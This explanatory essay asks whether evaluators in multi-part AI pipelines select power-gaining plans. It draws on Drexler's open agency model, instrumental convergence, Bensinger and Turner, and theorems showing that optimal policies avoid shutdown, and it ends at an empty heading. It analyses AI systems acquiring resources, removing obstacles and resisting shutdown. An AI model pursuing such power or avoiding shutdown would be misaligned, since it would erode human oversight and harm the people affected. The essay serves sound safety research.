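# Do evaluators in multi-part AI systems favour plans that gain power?

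## How could a system seek power if none of its parts does?

An AI system can handle a large task in steps, each done by a different part. A proposer writes candidate plans on request, an evaluator (an AI model or a human) scores or ranks them, and an executor carries out the plan with the best score. The criterion is the rule the evaluator uses to score a plan, such as its probability of success or its cost.

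Some researchers favour pipelines for safety reasons. Much of the older writing on AI risk concerns a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans to achieve a goal. Such an agent would gather resources and resist shutdown because both help it achieve that goal. A pipeline need not contain an agent like this, but it does select among competing plans, and a plan can be selected because it gathers resources or removes obstacles. A pipeline that repeatedly selected such plans would gain power, even though an inspector who examined each part separately might find nothing wrong.

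### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, which he wrote at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for giving consequential tasks to pipelines instead of "unitary agents". He starts from large language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. He says these models do not seek goals. They respond to a prompt with varied outputs, most of which go unused, and a plan can be one of these outputs.

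In Drexler's proposal, a person states the goal in a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a rough precedent for the plan, and several generative models return different plans. Critics that work independently of one another compare the plans and help select one. Executors with bounded assignments carry it out in small increments, and monitors assess the results so that the plan can change. Drexler has in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already require many skills over a long period. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for board games and driving. In his later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans and AI systems advise them. A commenter on the original post assumed that an AI model could also evaluate the plans, and the argument below does not depend on who is right.

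Drexler expects several benefits from this arrangement. A proposer responds to whatever goal the next prompt contains, rather than defending one goal against change as an agent might. It also has to write out plans that a single agent might keep to itself, in a form that other parts can act on, and a poorly explained plan is a good one to reject. His only comment on power-seeking is that bounded tasks come with limits on time and budget.

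He adds that the model describes roles and relationships but leaves open which systems fill them. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and an arbitrarily capable AI model could fill any role or all of them. A very capable AI model might have goals of its own and abuse its position, in which case one part does seek power, as in the older worry. Even if no part seeks power, a more capable proposer finds more ways to reach the goal, including some that involve controlling other people's resources, and a more capable evaluator is better at recognising that these work.

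### Instrumental convergence and power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In an early statement of it, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By a drive he meant a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so actions that allow this score very badly by its own standard. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these are useful for almost any goal, including playing chess.

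Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its usual form. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He adds that an agent may find further resources not worthwhile if they are hard to acquire or if competitors of similar strength already hold them.

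Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file it. Agents with many different goals can therefore take the same intermediate step without having any urge to take it. If so, the lack of an urge for power in each part of a pipeline is weak evidence about which steps the pipeline will take.

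*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2019 paper that gave the idea of power a mathematical form, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it is useful for many purposes, while a physically restrained person has little power because they can achieve few goals. An action "seeks power" if it leads to states in which the agent has more power, whether or not the agent intends that result.

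It is less obvious that these claims apply to a pipeline. Omohundro counted anything as an intelligent system if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, however it is built. Viewed from outside, a pipeline whose evaluator ranks plans by probability of success arguably fits this description. None of its parts does, because the proposer does not act, the evaluator neither acts nor plans, and the executor does not choose. Bostrom wrote of agents that have goals and reason about means. It is debatable whether his inference carries over to a system whose goal is in a prompt and whose reasoning is spread across several parts.

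### Two plans for a vaccine plant

Suppose a health ministry asks a pipeline for a plan to build a vaccine plant and have it running within three years. The proposer returns several plans, and two reach the final comparison. In the modest plan, the ministry leases a site, orders equipment and materials from existing suppliers, hires staff and applies for the usual inspection. In the ambitious plan, the ministry does all this and also buys the firms that make the vials and filters, secures several spare sites in case the first falls through, and pays lobbyists to get an inspection rule removed because it could delay the opening.

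The ambitious plan is a power-gaining plan, meaning one that acquires resources, keeps options open or removes obstacles beyond what the task itself consists of. Acquiring land and concrete for a building project doesn't count, since that is part of building, but owning the region's supply of vials does because it goes beyond the task.

The evaluator scores each plan by the probability that the plant opens on time. Suppose it gives the modest plan 70 per cent and the ambitious one 85 per cent, and that both estimates are accurate. The ambitious plan scores higher, so the executor buys the firms, secures the sites and hires the lobbyists.

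It is hard to find the part that sought power. The proposer wrote the modest plan as readily as the other, and nothing in its situation depended on which plan won. The evaluator correctly assessed the prospects of success. The executor followed instructions, each of which may have been lawful. Someone might have objected if the ministry had asked for a criterion that favours control over suppliers, but it only asked for a plant that opens on time.

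Drexler's main defence against misconduct by the parts does not apply to this case. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that collusion requires cooperation towards a shared, improper goal, and that competitors, critics and monitors with opposed roles make such cooperation difficult. Drexler adds elsewhere that defectors already make large human conspiracies harder, and that deliberately making AI systems diverse would make conspiracies among them harder still. Both points are plausible, but in the vaccine case there is no conspiracy to defect from, and an honest critic who checks whether the ambitious plan would work will report that it would.

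Whose power has grown depends partly on who controls the firms and sites, which belong to the ministry on paper. If officials run them and can sell them again, the ministry gains power at the expense of competitors and of the public that the inspection rule protected. But the next time the ministry uses the pipeline, the proposer can write plans that use the same firms and sites, so more goals will be within reach than before. If executors also manage the new holdings from day to day, the ministry's control may become rather nominal. The definition of power requires someone to say who the agent is, and in a pipeline that can change from one task to the next without anyone deciding to change it.

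### Three claims that are easily confused

Discussions of the subject tend to move quickly from the usefulness of power to its pursuit. Bostrom's own formulation does so with the single word "implying". *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the thesis that power is a useful subgoal across the relevant goals from the further thesis that superintelligent agents will pursue such subgoals. For a pipeline the step needs one more division, since scoring and acting happen in different places:

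1. Power-gaining plans would help to achieve the goal.
2. Power-gaining plans score higher than the alternatives under the evaluator's criterion.
3. The pipeline selects power-gaining plans and carries them out.

Gaining power can help a plan succeed even if the evaluator doesn't favour plans that gain it. If the ministry's criterion is cost, the ambitious plan will probably be rejected because it involves buying several firms, however much owning them would help. It will probably also be rejected if the evaluator doesn't predict a shortage of vials, and so gives the plan no credit for owning the manufacturer. Conversely, an evaluator that mistakes scale for quality may give a high score to acquisitions that would not help at all.

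The second claim can be true while the third is false. The proposer may never write an ambitious plan, an official may strike out the lobbying, or the executor may have no authority to buy companies. Much depends on the proposer, because an evaluator can only choose among the plans it is given. One commenter on Drexler's post estimated that evaluators could not economically read more than about four billion proposals. Choosing one of four billion conveys 32 bits of information (2 to the power of 32 is roughly 4.3 billion), whereas a serious plan contains kilobytes, so the commenter concluded that selection contributes little of the scheme's value. That reasoning is sound for the detail of a plan, but an evaluator that adds almost nothing to the detail can still determine whether a power-gaining plan goes ahead. Picking out that kind of plan takes about ten bits if one proposal in a thousand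 is power-gaining, and one bit if half of them are.

### Corporations, states and ant colonies

The most direct objection to the idea that separate roles keep a system from having its own goals also comes from the comments on the post. One reader wrote that a system of many parts can have properties that the parts lack. The reader's examples were corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, whose goals can be notoriously hard to change. Even if every part were ethical, the whole could drift somewhere that nobody would like, as happens with misaligned corporations full of good people. The ant colony is perhaps the clearest example, because its members have no view of the whole. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes harvester ants that each follow simple rules about scent trails, while the colony behaves as a goal-directed system with little central control.

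In a related exchange in the same thread, one commenter warned of "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget", even among agents that are individually well behaved. Another replied that the AI that writes a plan is not the AI that carries it out and so cannot hijack the work, and that operators who catch a model in a deception will stop using it. The first commenter answered that they had already assumed honest parts and were worried about the overall system. That answer seems right, because logs and separate executors protect against a disloyal part, and the vaccine plant has no disloyal parts.

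The separation of roles still offers a partial reply to the comparison with corporations. Drexler could hardly reject the comparison, since he takes human institutions as his model: planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units carry out bounded tasks, and spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything. But Drexler argues that AI components need not bring the personal agendas and ambitions that people do. This difference matters, since corporations and ministries defend themselves partly because the people inside them have salaries, careers and standing to lose. Developers train AI models for performance on tasks, and a proposer with no stake in a project's survival will write a plan to close a plant as readily as a plan to build one. To the extent that members' interests keep an institution fixed on its goals, an AI pipeline could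 be easier to redirect than a firm.

But firms also gain power without anyone needing a personal interest in it. For example, a board might compare two investment proposals on expected return and choose the one that ties up the suppliers because its return is higher. A pipeline with an evaluator in place of the board behaves in the same way. A goal in a prompt can also become hard to change. A plan that binds the ministry to ten-year contracts with heavy withdrawal penalties may raise the probability that the plant opens, since it makes cancellation expensive. The ministry can write a new prompt, but it still has to honour the contracts. Retraining or replacing the models would not help, because the commitments created by earlier plans are what make the change difficult.

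The corporation analogy shows that a whole can have aims that its parts lack, but not how often this would happen or how strong the effect would be, so it does not establish that pipelines will behave like corporations. The commenter who raised the objection complained that Drexler's proposal lacked technical grounding and asked for comparisons from control theory, game theory and several other fields, but the analogy is just as informal. Drexler calls analyses of instrumental convergence "often correct given their conditions". The condition is that a system persistently pursues an unbounded goal, and he denies that a pipeline with bounded tasks meets it. The same commenter saw no reason why a single agent could not also be given limits of time and budget. If that is correct, and if the limits are what keeps power-gaining plans from winning, then separating the roles contributes less to safety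 on this point than Drexler's contrast between agents and agencies suggests.

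## Why would power-gaining plans score well under many criteria?

The ambitious plan for the vaccine plant won because the ministry asked for the highest probability of success. It could have asked for the cheapest plan, the fastest, or the easiest to undo. Changing the criterion might not avoid the problem, because gaining power can raise a plan's score under more than one. A power-gaining plan can include buying suppliers, holding spare sites and getting a rule repealed, and these steps affect the score in different ways.

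The table shows how each kind of step tends to change a plan's score if the rest of the plan stays the same.

| Criterion | Acquiring resources | Keeping options open | Removing obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Raises it: protects against shortages | Raises it: provides a fallback | Raises it: leaves fewer ways to fail |
| Expected value | Raises it if the benefit exceeds the price | Raises it if the fallback is worth its upkeep | Often raises it, especially if harm to others is left out |
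| Worst-case result | Reserves raise it, debts lower it | Usually raises it | Raises it if the obstacle causes the worst case |
| Speed | Lowers it for short tasks, may raise it for long ones | Lowers it slightly unless the first choice fails | Raises it if removal is quicker than compliance |
| Cost | Lowers it unless someone else pays | Lowers it | Raises it if removal is cheaper than compliance |
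| Reversibility | Little effect if resale is easy | Raises it for whoever holds the options | Usually lowers it |
| Legality | Little effect, apart from theft and some takeovers | Little effect | Lowers it for bribery, not for lobbying |

### From probability of success to legality

Probability of success is the criterion most favourable to power. Adding a step that doesn't interfere with the others can't lower a plan's probability of success, because the new plan works in every situation in which the old one did, and perhaps in others. Suppose that owning the vial and filter firms adds 7 percentage points to the modest plan's 70 per cent, the spare sites add 3, and repealing the inspection rule adds 5, which gives the ambitious plan its 85 per cent. The evaluator would still favour buying the firms if doing so added only a tenth of a point and cost a billion dollars, because the price is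 not part of the score.

Some power-gaining steps interfere with the task. Buying the suppliers may trigger an inquiry by the competition authority, and officials who run a filter company have less time for the plant. The advantage of gaining power also shrinks when a task is easy. If the modest plan had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, no other plan could beat it by more than 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the error in any realistic estimate.

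Expected value brings in the price. The evaluator multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the costs. An extra step then improves the score if

Δp × V > c,

where Δp is the rise in the probability of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the step. Suppose that opening on time is worth $1 billion to the ministry. Lobbying costs $2 million and brings an expected benefit of $50 million, so it passes easily. The spare sites cost $40 million and bring $30 million, so they fail. The firms cost $300 million and bring $70 million, so they fail too, unless the evaluator notices that the ministry could resell them afterwards for $250 million. That reduces their net cost to $50 million, and they pass. If success were worth $10 billion, all three steps would pass without any resale. An expected-value criterion therefore restrains acquisition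 on ordinary tasks much more than on tasks with very high stakes.

These sums omit the inspection rule's benefit to the public. An evaluator that counted the expected harm from contaminated vaccines might reject the lobbying, but one that counts only value to the ministry has no basis for rejecting it.

It isn't obvious that buying the firms increases the ministry's power. The ministry gives up $300 million that it could have spent on almost anything and gets control over vials, which have fewer uses. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but warns that it may be of limited use for prediction. Without substantive information about an agent's goals, one cannot always rank its options by power. This makes it hard for an outsider to predict whether a pipeline will gain power without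 knowing which tasks people will give it. The pipeline's evaluator does not need such a ranking, because it has a goal and a criterion.

Under a worst-case criterion, the evaluator compares plans by the worst outcomes it considers possible, however unlikely. Spare sites do well here because they provide a fallback if the first site floods. They may do better than under probability of success, since a remote danger counts as much as a likely one and there is always another remote danger to insure against. Cash reserves help for the same reason. But borrowing to buy suppliers can score badly, because the ministry could end up with no plant and several bankrupt firms. The scores also depend on which outcomes the evaluator considers. If it includes a contaminated batch that the inspection would have caught, repealing the rule makes the worst case worse. If the worst outcome of every plan is that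 the plant never opens, all the plans tie.

Takeovers take time, so a speed criterion counts against buying suppliers when the ministry needs a plant within months. Over ten years, buying them may be quicker than waiting behind other customers. Spare sites take time to prepare and save time only if the first site fails. Repealing the inspection rule helps if the inspection delays the opening and repeal is quicker than compliance. Lobbying for two years to avoid a four-month inspection would slow the plan down. Ignoring the rule would be faster than repealing it or complying with it, so a ministry that cares about speed probably needs a second criterion as well.

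Cost separates the three kinds of step most clearly. It counts against buying firms and renting unused land, but if complying with the inspection rule costs $15 million and getting it repealed costs $2 million, the cheapest plan includes lobbying for repeal. A cost criterion also does not count against resources that someone else pays for, such as land that the ministry takes by compulsory purchase below its market price. The result also depends on the period considered, because renting may be cheaper for one plant and owning cheaper for twenty.

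The ministry could instead score plans by how easily it can undo them. Repealing the inspection rule scores badly, because the inspectors find other jobs and the industry will resist the rule's return. Buying a firm scores fairly well if the ministry can sell it again, and badly if the firm's competitors close in the meantime. Keeping options open scores best, but it is also one way a plan gains power. A ministry that holds land in six regions can easily change its mind, but everyone else has fewer sites to choose from. The criterion therefore has to specify who must be able to reverse the plan.

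Legality usually works as a filter, and some other criterion ranks the plans that pass. The filter removes theft, bribery and some takeovers, but every step of an ambitious plan may be lawful. A plan can also change the law, and one that gets a rule repealed lets more plans pass next time. If the evaluator measures legality by the risk of prosecution, a plan that weakens the prosecutor may score better than one that simply obeys the law.

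Removing obstacles therefore scores well under more of these criteria than acquiring resources does. A ministry that didn't want to own a filter company might switch from ranking plans by probability of success to ranking them by cost. It might then avoid buying the company but still hire the lobbyists.

### Are the plans themselves dangerous?

Some researchers claim that plans for a hard enough goal are dangerous in themselves, whoever makes them and for whatever reason. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, set out this view in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write in any formal language, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. His example is fast whole-brain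 emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to carry out the randomly drawn plan would very probably kill all humans.

He gives three reasons. The knowledge and technology needed for such a task are usually enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates threats. Humans are both a resource and a threat, since our bodies and food are made of useful matter and we could build a rival AI. He accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not. Zack Davis made the point more briefly in a group discussion, saying that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, and not about the psychology of AI.

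The second reason has a simple mathematical form. Among plans that succeed, the ratio of power-gaining plans to others is

(ratio among all plans) × (success rate of power-gaining plans ÷ success rate of the others).

Suppose that only one plan in a thousand involves gathering resources on a vast scale, but that such plans succeed one time in a hundred and other plans one time in a million. About 91 per cent of the successful plans would then be of the resource-gathering kind. In the vaccine example, ambitious plans succeed 85 per cent of the time and modest ones 70 per cent. If half of the proposals are ambitious, about 55 per cent of the successful ones are too, which is only slightly more than half. So the argument depends on a large gap between the two success rates. Bensinger gives reasons to expect one for very hard goals, but he doesn't estimate it, and he gives no reason to think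 that a vaccine plant is such a goal.

A weighting in favour of short plans would count against plans that spell out steps for gathering resources, because those steps add length. But a short plan can still have very large effects if it consists of instructions for building a machine that will work out the rest.

Bensinger thinks that current methods are on track to produce systems that resemble a random draw of plans more than they resemble a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that plans seem safe to us because the ones we meet are weak or come from human brains, whereas AI models lack the traits that humans share and won't stay weak indefinitely. One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favours simple solutions, so even a random draw from all the networks that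 perform well would be the wrong picture, but was unsure how much this mattered to Bensinger's argument. It might not matter much, since a simple network could still write dangerous plans.

### Turner's reply

Alexander Turner, lead author on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, replied to Davis and Bensinger in January 2026, arguing that they were not describing instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an AI reason to take similar steps. Bensinger's thought experiment involves a single goal and concerns most of the plans that would achieve it. Turner named this second idea success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour by the AI.

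For a pipeline, instrumental convergence concerns what happens across the different tasks people give it, while success-conditioned convergence concerns the proposals for a single task.

Either claim can be true without the other. The best plan for almost every task might gain power even if dozens of modest plans would also work. An evaluator that always chose the best plan would then choose one that gains power on almost every task, while a random choice among the successful plans would usually be harmless. Conversely, one exceptionally hard task might have mostly dangerous solutions even if most other tasks have safe ones.

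Turner mainly objects that neither claim follows from facts about the world alone. Saying that most successful plans are dangerous requires a way to weight the plans, and weighting them by length, for example, already assumes something about which plans an AI will produce. An AI averse to lying would settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if both wanted the same result. Instrumental convergence also needs assumptions about how an AI turns goals into plans. Turner's theorems require the AI's choice to be retargetable, meaning that changing the goal can redirect the choice to other outcomes.

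He illustrates the role of the world with a hallway that has bananas behind a one-way door at one end and apples behind a one-way door at the other. Someone with only a few minutes can't eat both, whatever they want and however they think. The layout determines which plans are possible and what each one gives up, but not which door the person takes.

The same applies to safety. Suppose one planner always takes the plan with the highest probability of success, and another does the same after excluding every dangerous plan. The second will succeed less often if the safest plans are not also the most effective. Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. In the vaccine example it is 15 percentage points, if we treat the ambitious plan as dangerous and the modest one as safe. The size of the tax depends on the world, but the planner's way of choosing determines whether it accepts the lower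 chance of success. The danger comes from the task if no safe plan exists, and entirely from the planner if safe plans are just as good. Turner places most cases between these extremes.

One reader replied that Turner's argument had not ruled out explanations based on counting plans. The reader gave the example of someone who tries to trap more than 55 per cent of a gas's particles in one of two connected containers by sliding shut the opening between them. A device that tracked the particles could in principle succeed, but the best simple explanation of why an ordinary person will fail is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. Similarly, the number of dangerous plans might explain why a particular AI would cause harm, even though a different AI could in principle avoid it. The reader did not claim to know whether it does.

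The reply is fair, but the comparison with gas helps only if the proposer's choices are as unrelated to danger as a hand on a door is to the gas particles. A proposer that learned from human writing will tend to produce plans like those people write, at least for familiar tasks, and most people who plan a factory do not plan to take over an industry. Bensinger doubts that this would last if such systems became capable of something like whole-brain emulation, since most ways of imitating humans successfully don't involve being like a human inside. Counting possible plans can't settle the dispute, because it is about which plans a trained system will produce.

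### What the proposer and the evaluator contribute

Turner uses "AI psychology" for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its search methods and hard constraints as well as its goals. The term is misleading for a pipeline, because much of the "psychology" is the arrangement of the parts. The proposer determines the distribution over plans, and the evaluator applies a rule to select from them. Bensinger's thought experiment corresponds to a pipeline few people would build, in which the proposer writes every possible kind of plan and the evaluator picks at random from those that would succeed.

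Designers might well build an evaluator that ranks proposals by probability of success and takes the best. This can favour power much more strongly than picking a successful plan at random. Suppose there are equal numbers of ambitious and modest plans for the vaccine plant, and every ambitious plan has an 85 per cent chance of success and every modest one 70. Picking at random from the successful plans yields an ambitious one about 55 per cent of the time, while picking the plan with the highest score yields one every time.

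Turner thinks someone could validly make a similar but weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success produces, by default, planners that select dangerous plans, largely because so many possible plans are unsafe. He does not claim to have established this. Unlike Davis's version, it includes an assumption about how the planner chooses.

In a pipeline, the conjecture may hold even if few of the proposed plans are unsafe. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is power-gaining, that the proposals are independent, and that the evaluator scores every power-gaining plan above every other. With ten proposals, the chance that at least one is power-gaining, and so wins, is about 1 per cent. With a hundred it is about 10 per cent, with a thousand about 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. A ministry that asks for more proposals in the hope of a better plan therefore also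 raises the chance of selecting a power-gaining one. The effect weakens if the scores overlap, and it disappears if the proposer never writes such plans or if the evaluator's criterion favours other plans.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is an essay in the form of a story about how a proposer with no goals could produce a power-gaining plan. A user asks a text-prediction model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code. The model has no wants or memory. It writes the program because its training made it good at finding effective answers, and this was one it could find.

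The story has two endings. In one, the user runs the program, which copies and improves itself and eventually kills the user. In the other, which the essay treats as the true one, the user reads the code, sees that nobody can tell what it would do, and buys the paperclips. The model is the same in both, so the user's decision as evaluator makes the difference. The essay argues that the danger comes from optimisation and that agents are a tool optimisation finds. One critical comment objected that agency and optimisation power are not independent under any reasonable definition. That seems right about the program, which has a stated goal and pursues it. But the model that wrote the program could still lack goals, and a pipeline is at risk as long as a proposer without goals can propose building something that has them.

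The ministry can therefore reduce the danger by using either a proposer that rarely writes power-gaining plans or a criterion that ranks them below other plans. Redesigning the pipeline can't change how much less successful a safe plan would be in the real world. If rivals use pipelines that rank by success alone, a ministry that accepts 70 per cent may lose out to one that insists on 85. Turner regards this as a separate argument about economic competition, which again depends on how planners trade safety against success.

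### Must one part contain the dangerous planning?

Another objection from Drexler's critics concerns ability more than selection. Before publishing the open agency model, Drexler had argued for dividing AI into separate services. Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares responded to an "Imaginary Eric" who defended that idea in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, warning that he might be misrepresenting the real one. Soares argued that either the separate services fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling an advanced AI. He also expected undivided systems to become dangerous before humans with divided ones could prevent it.

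Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answered that this objection confuses his services model with his separate argument about collusion, which assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence. He adds that intelligence is a property, like the capacity to solve problems, and need not belong to a mind. He also thinks systems his critics would call weak can excel at engineering design and strategic planning if the tasks have limits on time and resources. So he rejects the first half of the dilemma and denies that the second half is as serious as it sounds, because a part can be highly capable without being an agent with its own plans.

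The designer of a related scheme, the open agency architecture, conceded more. One part of that scheme does contain "enough AGI", as Soares predicted, and searches for engineering solutions. The designer would direct it with a formal specification of the objective and check its output mathematically against a model of the world. The designer accepted that the scheme avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could defer forever, and offered it as a stopgap. Another commenter thought the central problem was the less ambitious one of building a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive task requires without killing anyone. The commenter warned that such proposals can play a "shell game" with whatever produces the large effects on the world, moving it from one part to another so that each looks harmless in turn.

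This last warning applies to any pipeline for difficult tasks, because some part has to work out how to build the plant or the brain emulation. In most designs that part is the proposer. Soares is right that dividing the roles doesn't remove the need for this ability. But his dilemma concerns what a capable part might do by itself, whereas the vaccine pipeline gained power without any part seeking it.

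No single part has to produce the whole plan, either. A ministry could use one proposer for the site, another for supplies and a third for regulation, each with its own evaluator. The first might recommend spare land, the second buying the vial manufacturer and the third repealing the inspection rule. Each recommendation could be the best answer to a narrow question, yet together they would have the executor carry out the ambitious plan. To notice this beforehand, someone would have to read the three recommendations together and ask what the ministry would control afterwards.

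## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking prove?

The vaccine plant example shows how a power-gaining plan could win, but its numbers are hypothetical. Several researchers have proved theorems about the usefulness of power that don't depend on such numbers. Each theorem is about a single agent in a simplified world and establishes which choices suit the goals that agent might have. The theorems hold only under fairly specific conditions.

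### A small world with rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions, and gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents a goal. A policy picks an action in each state. Turner and his co-authors keep the states, actions and probabilities fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions, whereas engineers usually fix the reward function and look for the policy that earns the most reward.

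The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value, and at 0.5 it keeps about 0.1 per cent.

The paper's main example is a very small world. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave. Going left leads to a pair of states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to go straight back to L1. Going right leads to a similar pair, R1 and R2, except that the agent can stay in either.

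A visit distribution records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stays in L1 forever, L1's total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent starts in L1 and alternates with L2, the totals are about 5.3 for L1 and 4.7 for L2. The policy's value is the sum of each state's total multiplied by its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore lists the agent's options there, whatever its goal.

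### Measuring POWER

If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, one can measure it by taking many reward functions, finding the best value the agent could get under each, and averaging. Two adjustments turn this average into POWER. The agent has no control over the reward of the state it is already in, so the definition subtracts that reward. Total value also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the definition scales it down:

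POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of the current state s and V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent earns the same reward r at every step, so V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the current reward leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2.

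In R1 the agent can spend every future step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The same calculation therefore gives the average of the larger of two uniform random draws, which is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a single draw. L1's POWER falls between these values, at about 0.58 when γ is close to 1, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before. The second freely available option adds 1/6 to POWER and the sixth adds 1/42. If spare sites worked like this, the first would add much more to the ministry's power than the fifth.

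One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than entering shutdown, at least when rewards are uniform. But POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards nothing but shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To say that going right tends to seek power, Turner and his co-authors needed a statement that did not depend on one particular average.

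### Swapping rewards between states

The mathematical results compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions made by reassigning its numbers among the states. A pipeline's criterion has an orbit too. If a criterion gives 10 points to a working vaccine plant and none to an empty field, its orbit includes a criterion that gives 10 points to the empty field and none to the plant.

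In the paper, a statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly support it as strictly oppose it. This sense of "most" is weak because an even split is enough, but demanding because the condition must hold in every orbit separately. The paper extends the definition to probability distributions over reward functions, so it also covers someone who is unsure what the goal will be.

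The proof also uses the idea of one set of options containing a copy of another, which means that swapping some states in pairs turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the example, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns staying in L1 into staying in R1, and alternating between the left-hand states into alternating between the right-hand ones. The right therefore contains a copy of the left. The right also includes the option of staying in R2, which has no counterpart on the left, so the left does not contain a copy of the right.

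If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, the same swap of rewards reverses that preference. After the swap, going right is worth at least what going left was worth before, and going left is worth at most what going right was worth before, so going right is strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as favour left.

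The theorem on keeping options open applies this argument to any two actions, a and b, in the same state, provided that the options after a contain a copy of the options after b. Its two conclusions each need a further condition:

- a is optimal for most reward functions compared with b, if the agent can get from the current state to the states that follow a or b only by taking one of these actions now (or an action with identical effects).
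- a seeks more POWER than b for most reward functions, if the agent cannot return to the current state after taking b.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate, although at a rate of zero the two actions may tie. At any rate strictly between 0 and 1, the preference for a is strict in at least some orbits if a offers an additional option that is the only best one for some reward function. The paper suggests, for example, that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would strictly reduce the robot's options.

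They concede that real environments rarely have the symmetry this theorem requires, because two branches of a decision have to match state for state, including the timing and probabilities along the way. A second theorem relaxes this requirement by considering only the agent's long-run average reward per step. Events along the way then make no difference, so the theorem compares the patterns in which the agent can end up, such as staying in one state or repeating a cycle of states for ever.

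If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with any pattern outside the two sets that could be best for some reward function, then a result holds for most reward functions. The policies with the best average reward are at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. For example, if one door leads to ten states where an agent can stay forever and another leads to only one, most reward functions favour the first door.

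Shutdown is the most important case. The agent can't leave that state, so entering it rules out every other long-run outcome. If at least two others are available, most reward functions strictly favour one of them over shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a neighbouring ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. The best policies therefore tend to avoid the ghost, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's score. Agents needn't avoid states they can leave, though. A robot will tend not to idle for ever in the middle of a particular room, but it may well pass through.

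The theorems do not prove that optimal behaviour always seeks POWER, and an appendix gives a counterexample. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three resting places, while another leads more directly to two of the same three. With uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, the first action has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is optimal only a third of the time, because the second action reaches the other two resting places sooner. Similarly, a ministry that prepared five spare sites before starting work could end up with more options but a later opening date.

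### Does the decision-maker have to be optimal?

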